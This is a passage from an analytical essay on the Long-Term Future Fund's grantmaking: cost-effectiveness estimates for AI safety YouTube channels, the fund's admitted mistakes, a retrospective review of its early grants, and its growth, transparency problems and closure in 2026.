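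Ten cents a view is weak evidence that the grants were good, even though it seems cheap. The managers wanted capable people to take up AI safety research, but a view count includes people who left after a minute, already worked in the field, or would have found it anyway. It also can't settle Habryka's worry about growth, since a harmful influx of newcomers would produce just as many views as a useful one.

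#### The 2025 comparison of channels

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to do better by measuring how long people watched and how much that time was worth. Both had ties to Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects. In Manifund's copy of the study, Chen wrote that AI safety videos were among the site's most popular projects and that Manifund might support more of them.

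They multiplied a video's views by its length and by the share of it that people watched, which they took to be 33 percent unless a creator gave them better data. They then multiplied the minutes by three weights:

- The quality of the audience, with 1 for a randomly chosen human and more for someone with more influence or more potential to help.
- The fidelity of the message, meaning how important it is and how well the video gets it across. The average Miles video counts as 1.
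- The alignment of the message with the evaluator's own values, from −1 to 1.

Dividing the result by the cost gives quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. They said good channels reached about 150 to 300, and they estimated that YouTube advertising buys about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

For Miles, they assumed a total cost of $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years, and estimated 31.6 million minutes of viewing. That is about 32 minutes per dollar, four times as many as advertising would buy but few compared with the other channels. When the commenter Michael Dickens ranked ten channels by views per dollar instead, Miles came seventh, with about seven views per dollar. His high score depends almost entirely on his quality weights, which multiply to 12, mostly because of his audience, and raise the score to about 380, above the range for a good channel.

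Abramovitch had reasons for the high audience weight. When he asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, essentially everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of the videos. He acknowledged that the sample was biased, since he had found most of these people at a shared workspace and a regular social event in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi, a video-maker the study rated poorly, argued that people think of Miles first mainly because he was the earliest. The fidelity weight is not independent evidence in Miles's favour either, because the study used his videos as the standard.

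The cost and viewing figures were also unreliable. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants, and that people had watched his channel for 46.4 million minutes. He estimated a total of 143.7 million minutes including his Computerphile videos. The table applies the same weight of 12 to each set of figures.

| Figures used | Cost | Minutes watched | Minutes per dollar | Quality-adjusted |
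| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abramovitch and Chen's estimate | $1 million | 31.6 million | 32 | 380 |
| Miles's figures, own channel only | $300,000 | 46.4 million | 155 | 1,860 |
| Miles's figures, with Computerphile | $300,000 | 143.7 million | 479 | 5,750 |

Chen defended the higher cost because it included the value of the years when Miles funded himself. Including those years seems right for judging the videos as a whole, but a donor deciding whether to give Miles another grant would care more about what the extra money buys. The last row is probably too favorable, since Computerphile has its own costs and audience.

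Trazzi had a similar complaint about his TikTok clips. He calculated a score of 389 per dollar, compared with the study's 18, because he thought the study had undercounted minutes and overstated his costs. Abramovitch stood by the cost figure, since he had also counted other creators' unpaid work as a cost. With corrections this large, the ranking is little help to a funder choosing between two channels.

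#### Counting actions instead of minutes

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi also questioned the measure itself, arguing that funders who want people to act should count actions instead of viewer-minutes. His example was a video from a small channel, Siliconversations, that urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A collaboration between the campaign group ControlAI and the channel Rational Animations got 1.4 million views but, as far as Trazzi could learn from the people involved, far fewer emails.

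This is a good argument against watch time, but emails would be a poor measure of Miles's work. As Trazzi acknowledged, a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years, and click counts don't capture that. The three people who told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles are closer to what the LTFF was paying for. Three is only a minimum, from a small and biased sample, and some of them might have entered the field anyway. Even so, three careers would be a decent return on $99,000, or on $300,000.

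The value of new recruits also depends on whether the field has room for them. If Gleave was right that AI safety organisations can grow only slowly, past some point each extra recruit mostly adds to the competition for jobs. At that point, a funder would do better to pay for mentoring or new organisations.

Many more people also make videos like Miles's now. 80,000 Hours (2025) started a video programme and reported that its first two long videos had cost $0.11 and $0.39 per hour of engagement, including staff time. Miles's own figures also come to about $0.39 per hour watched, while Abramovitch and Chen's estimate comes to $1.90. Rational Animations alone has spent about $4.4 million. Habryka argued in 2019 that Miles was the only skilled person working full-time on such videos. That was a strong reason to fund him then, but it no longer holds.

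## Mistakes admitted, and what later reviews found

Someone in the Long-Term Future Fund session asked what the fund's biggest mistake had been, or at least the biggest the managers could admit publicly. Gleave said that the fund had not told donors clearly enough what it paid for, and that the managers had too little time to work closely with the people they funded. Habryka agreed that both were among the biggest mistakes.

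Gleave wanted to work closely with about 10 percent of applicants, mainly organisations that would depend on the LTFF for much of their budget. The managers had turned down about a third of these applicants because the organisation's current direction didn't excite them, but he thought a more hands-on funder might do well to back them. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) counted 211 applications and 34 grants in 2020. If Gleave's proportions held that year, the fund turned down about seven applicants it might have backed if its managers had had more time.

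Vollmer added that some of the April 2019 grants "weren't good" and that some of the public criticism had been correct. He wouldn't name the grants because that might hurt the recipients. He also said that donors had suspected conflicts of interest in 2019 where there were none, or where the managers had handled them properly, but he recalled one the managers might have handled badly. He believed later improvements would prevent both kinds of mistake. His reason for not naming the grants is decent, but without the names donors couldn't check whether the improvements addressed the mistakes.

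### What donors thought they were paying for

Earlier in 2020, EA Funds had asked donors how likely they were to recommend the Long-Term Future Fund to a friend or colleague. The average answer was 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, which the fund called relatively low. Some contented donors gave low scores because their friends had no interest in longtermism, so the question was a poor measure of satisfaction. Donors' specific complaints are more useful. Some were surprised by how many grants went to AI, and Gleave said many were disappointed that the fund didn't support work on climate change.

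The donation website may have caused some of the surprise. It used to offer a default split between the funds, so a donor who accepted it could pay for AI safety research without choosing to. EA Funds changed the site so that donors had to select each fund themselves. It also added a climate fund run by another organisation, Founders Pledge, and Vollmer emailed the donors who had complained and suggested that they switch.

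The managers edited the LTFF's own page too, but an anonymous commenter thought it was still misleading. According to its first sentence, the fund addressed global catastrophic risks, "especially potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics". The statement that grants had so far prioritised AI came about 1,500 words later. When Vollmer posted a spreadsheet of all the grants, the commenter sorted them roughly by subject:

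- AI had received over half the money, about 19 times as much as pandemics.
- Pandemics had received five grants, worth $114,000.
- Forecasting had received 2.5 times as much as pandemics, and rationality training more than four times as much.

Open Philanthropy, which also prioritised both risks, had spent only about $1.50 on AI for every dollar it spent on biosecurity.

Vollmer replied that the fund made few pandemic grants largely because few people applied for them. The page had to attract applicants as well as inform donors, and playing down pandemics might put off the few who did apply. Gleave argued that the first sentence was a better guide to what the fund might do next. If an excellent new biosecurity organisation applied, it could receive most of a round's funding. He thought new donors, who were mostly choosing between the LTFF and funds for quite different causes, needed to know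 the fund's aims more than its past grants. He also worried that published percentages would mislead people if the mix of applications suddenly changed.

The commenter had the better argument. Gleave's biosecurity organisation was hypothetical, and the commenter doubted that waiting for applications would produce one, since relatively few people in effective altruism worked on biosecurity and the big organisations were unlikely to apply to the LTFF. In addition, almost all the managers had backgrounds in AI. A sentence about past grants would have been easy to add near the top of the page, and Gleave agreed that ideally the page would give both.

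The fund later moved further towards AI. According to *Closing the LTFF*, it focused mostly on AI risk in its last few years, and in 2023 one manager thought it had made too many biosecurity grants. On the page for its successor, the *Transformative AI Fund*, EA Funds now warns donors that the new fund works almost exclusively on AI, and advises anyone who doubts that AI will be especially transformative or dangerous to give elsewhere.

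### Forecasts and follow-up

Another commenter asked whether the managers predicted how their grants would turn out. Habryka said they didn't, apart from informal notes on what would convince them that a grant had been a good idea. It is hard to turn a vague hope, such as a student becoming a good researcher, into a question with a definite answer. Habryka usually needed five to ten hours to write a useful set of forecasts for LessWrong, and he expected five "relatively disagreeable people" to take a long time to agree on the wording. At that rate, forecasts for all 34 grants made in 2020 would have taken 170 to 340 hours of unpaid work.

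The commenter pointed out that the managers didn't need to agree, because each could answer whichever questions seemed sensible. That would avoid the arguments, though someone would still have to write the questions.

Gleave thought the managers' scores already provided much of the value of a forecast, and suggested formal forecasts for larger grants whose main uncertainty was easy to define. Vollmer wanted quick forecasts for perhaps half the grants. In one version, the managers would estimate the chance that a trusted outsider, asked a year later, would rate their own excitement about the grant at 7 out of 10 or more. The rating would take little effort if the outsider already knew the project, and outsiders have less reason than the managers to defend the original decision. An outsider's excitement is only a rough guide to a grant's value, but the fund would have had predictions it could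 check.

All grantees had to report to CEA on how they had spent the money, and the managers examined grantees' past work in detail when they applied for renewals. The managers also looked back informally at grants that had been controversial or seemed unusually good or bad. Renewals give a skewed picture, though, because people whose projects failed are less likely to ask for more money.

One manager said that many grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation, and suggested evaluating a sample. The managers could improve later decisions by evaluating grants they had disagreed about. They could also let donors hold them to account by evaluating grants that donors had objected to or that involved possible conflicts of interest.

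### Sempere's review of the early grants

Sempere, who was not on the committee, made the first systematic check in 2021, at Gooen's suggestion. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* reviewed the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched briefly for each recipient on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He mostly avoided contacting people, partly to save time and partly to see how much he could learn without their help.

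He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. The LTFF had also given Sempere himself a grant in November 2020, so he was reviewing one of his own funders. He sorted the other grants by how they had done compared with expectations:

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
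| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40 percent. Part of him found it disappointing, though he thought it might mean that the fund had taken about the right amount of risk. The rate depends heavily on how one counts. The next table treats a grant as a success if it did at least as well as expected:

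| Grants counted | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 23 | 48% | 41% |
| Only the 17 with enough information | 65% | 63% |
| All 28, if every unknown or excluded grant failed | 39% | 33% |
| All 28, if every unknown or excluded grant succeeded | 79% | 81% |

The grants with little information were larger, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000 for the other 17, so they matter more when the results are weighted by money. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of these grants, he found several recipients had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard to judge. The 48 percent figure is therefore probably too low for those 23 grants, but the review can't show by how much.

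On the other hand, "as successful as expected" could be a fairly low standard, and Kocherga, the community centre in Moscow, met it. Its organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre open until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved online, with 8 to 12 events and about 100 to 120 registrations a week. Sempere thought the case for its impact was much the same as three years earlier. Habryka had cared most about whether talented Russians would make contact with researchers elsewhere, which attendance figures don't measure.

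A success rate is also a limited measure of hits-based giving, because a fund could succeed with most of its grants while achieving little. Sempere's categories don't distinguish a grant that slightly exceeded expectations from one valuable enough to justify the whole round of grants.

He did find that people performed significantly better if they had already done the kind of work they proposed. A fund could therefore require people to show what they can do before paying them, but it would then miss anyone who couldn't afford to start without pay.

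Sempere published only two of his individual assessments, because a mistaken or unwelcome verdict could harm someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He shared the rest with some of the managers, and a few found them at least somewhat useful. He suggested that the reports grantees already sent to CEA could make such reviews easier. Two years later, in the question session Linch opened in September 2023, one manager still listed careful retrospective evaluation among the things effective altruism funders should do but didn't.

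### Growth after 2020

One manager's estimate of $2 million for the next year soon proved too low. By May 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund had made 27 grants totaling $1.65 million since November, and it expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million that year.

Bergal had become chair in February 2021, after Wage left. She replaced the fund's three rounds a year with rolling applications, an idea she credited to Gooen, and thought this brought in good applications that other funders would have missed. From March 2022 to March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth $9.1 million. It accepted 30 percent of applications, up from 16 percent in 2020.

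Vollmer suggested in the session that $15 million a year by 2025 was a plausible goal. The fund almost certainly missed it. EA Funds put the LTFF's total since 2017 at just under $35 million, across more than 820 grants. The fund spent about $10 million of that in 2022, so spending $15 million in 2025 would have left less than $10 million for all the other years.

The committee didn't grow to match the work. Vollmer had hoped to recruit more managers and was considering a full-time grantmaking specialist, but by May 2021 the regular team had shrunk to Bergal, Gleave and Habryka. Bergal added permanent managers and temporary guests, many of whom soon left to focus on their main jobs. In 2023 managers generally worked three to ten hours a week, and EA Funds had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh.

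Lowering the hiring standard didn't help Bergal much. She couldn't fully trust a weaker manager's summary, so she felt she had to read the full application herself, and she was already holding up decisions.

Joel Becker, a commenter, asked why two funders of similar projects, Manifund and the FTX Future Fund, had found part-time grantmakers so easily. Bergal answered that their grantmakers could choose projects that excited them, in their own time, while an LTFF manager had to work through a steady stream of applications. Gleave had left the LTFF by then and was making grants through Manifund.

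The collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the Future Fund, made things worse. The LTFF received more applications just as money for this kind of work became scarcer. Its median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days, but the average across the fund's history was 54 days because some people waited far longer. The managers also put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that met their bar, since they didn't know how much money they would have. In a comment on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one applicant reported emailing twice in four months without a reply, and a manager apologised for missing the emails.

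In the September 2023 session, a commenter complained that the fund was failing at the basics and noted that it still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks. Linch largely accepted the criticism. Another manager thought it unfair because other funders in the field were slow too, and a commenter with fundraising experience guessed that ordinary foundations usually take three to six months. The LTFF may well have been faster than most, but applicants plan around the date they are given.

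By 2023, Gleave's second mistake had recurred in a worse form. The managers, who had lacked the time to advise organisations in 2020, now often lacked the time to answer applicants or talk to each other. A single manager evaluated most grants before the chair checked them. Bergal described a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". This also made it harder to learn from grants the managers had disagreed about, as they had suggested in 2020, because they now had few chances to disagree.

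Active grantmaking also suffered. A new manager said in 2023 that the fund did little or none of it and relied on whoever applied.

### Transparency and personal connections

When the fund got its grants database, Bergal stopped requiring payout reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. She had hoped they would write up grants voluntarily, but later thought it obvious that they wouldn't without encouragement. She also stopped requiring every grant to be public, and 11 percent of the money recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to unreported grants.

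Bergal defended both changes, saying they helped the fund make more good grants, which she valued more than adding to public knowledge. She had no particular reason to think the grants' quality had declined. But with so little follow-up, the managers might not have noticed a decline. The missing reports also made it harder for anyone else to look for one, because a reviewer needs to know what the managers expected of a grant to judge whether it did as well as expected.

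The managers already recused themselves from some decisions, and in 2020 EA Funds planned stricter rules for grants to their personal acquaintances. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, described a problem that such rules don't solve. She wrote in a comment on Bergal's post that managers with little time rely on their own networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they have heard of are much more likely to get money. She left for other reasons, but didn't return partly because she had become sceptical of moving money mostly within existing social circles with so little supervision. Even if a manager steps aside when a friend applies, the other managers may still favour the friend over a stranger, because they can ask their colleague about the friend.

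EA Funds seems never to have set up a lasting legible fund for longtermist donors, judging by the four current funds listed in the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, ran a longtermism fund. In 2023 an LTFF manager said that the Longview fund's grants directly substituted for Open Philanthropy's money, much as Vollmer had predicted would happen with a legible fund.

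### The closure and the successor

The managers announced the LTFF's closure on 11 August 2026, when the fund had about $3.7 million left. Around $2.8 million of this was for existing applications and other longtermist projects, and $0.9 million was for the Transformative AI Fund. The LTFF no longer takes applications or donations, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

*Lightcone Commons* listed about $2 million from the LTFF among the expected contributions to its first round, so Habryka was helping to send the fund's money through his own platform. Lightcone waived the 5 percent fee it would have charged the LTFF, about $100,000 on $2 million. A commenter welcomed the waiver but thought the larger conflict of interest was that many grant recipients were likely to be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

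The successor has taken up several of the old proposals. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it full-time and is hiring a full-time colleague. The fund plans to keep the database and publish quarterly reports with the reasons for a selection of grants. Grants that need privacy will appear only in the totals. EA Funds promised the first report before the end of 2026 and asked donors to judge the fund by these reports rather than by its launch announcement. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* lists the new fund as open to donations but doesn't recommend it, because the charity hasn't evaluated it yet.
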